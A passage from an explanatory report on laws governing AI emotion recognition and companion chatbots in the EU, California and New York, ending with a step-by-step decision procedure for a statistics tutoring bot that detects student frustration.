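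Emotion recognition systems that the ban does not cover count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added bans on AI systems for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It also extended companies' deadline for this group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

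The start date for the duty to inform people did not change. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are interacting with an AI or are exposed to emotion recognition, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so a score based only on text doesn't seem to require the emotion recognition notice. Data protection law may still apply to the score.

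California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could take it for human. They must also publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content that includes referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law makes no exception for users who would rather not see these referrals. The law firm ZwillGen thinks operators may need to monitor messages in real time to comply. New York has required a protocol for identifying suicidal thoughts since November 2025, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

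From July 2027, operators in California must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This number could easily mislead, because a high count might look like diligence. In the earlier example, a detector that acted on every alarm would produce 10,445 referrals, of which only 450 would be correct.

A second California law, Adam's Law, replaces the earlier rules for minors, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent with a linked account and tell the child it is doing so, unless notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child. It can also connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning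 teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the text makes this one of two options unless the operator knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves.

Adam's Law also limits who may switch off some protections. By default, a child's chatbot keeps no lasting memory of earlier conversations, sends no push notifications and limits use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They may use a child's personal information only as far as necessary for purposes such as providing the service and protecting safety, so a company would need legal advice before training a model on children's distress scores.

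### A decision procedure for a tutoring bot

For example, a company might run a statistics tutor used by the student who confuses standard deviation with standard error. The company wants to detect when she is frustrated and simplify the explanation.

1. Separate emergencies from everything else. Frustration with statistics isn't an emergency, so its score should neither trigger nor suppress the crisis response. The tutor offers crisis help to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, and no student setting turns this off.

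2. Check what the law allows. The company scores only the text of her messages, leaving out her face, voice and typing rhythm, and tells her that the tutor is an AI. If the tutor is also sociable enough to sustain a relationship, the company has to check whether it counts as a companion chatbot in California, and whether any users are under 18.

3. Try the simplest alternative. A button marked "show me a worked example" needs no detector. If students with the button do as well on the next day's exercise as students with automatic steering, the company can keep the button and drop the detector.

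4. If the detector might add something, run it without acting on it. Staff label a random sample of messages to find out how often it is wrong, and the company then turns steering on for a random group of students. It decides beforehand that a better score on the next day's exercise counts as success and a lower frustration score doesn't.

5. Choose the least intrusive arrangement that keeps the benefit. A teacher can't approve every change of style, but the student can. When the score is high, the tutor asks whether she would like a worked example, so a false alarm costs her one short question. Automatic changes are worth considering only if students who ignore the question clearly learn less than similar students whom the tutor steers without asking.

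6. Decide who can stop it. The student can turn the offers off for herself, and a named employee can turn them off for everyone without waiting for approval. The company repeats the comparison after each major update, and the employee ends the steering if steered students start to do worse on the exercise, even if their frustration scores are still falling.
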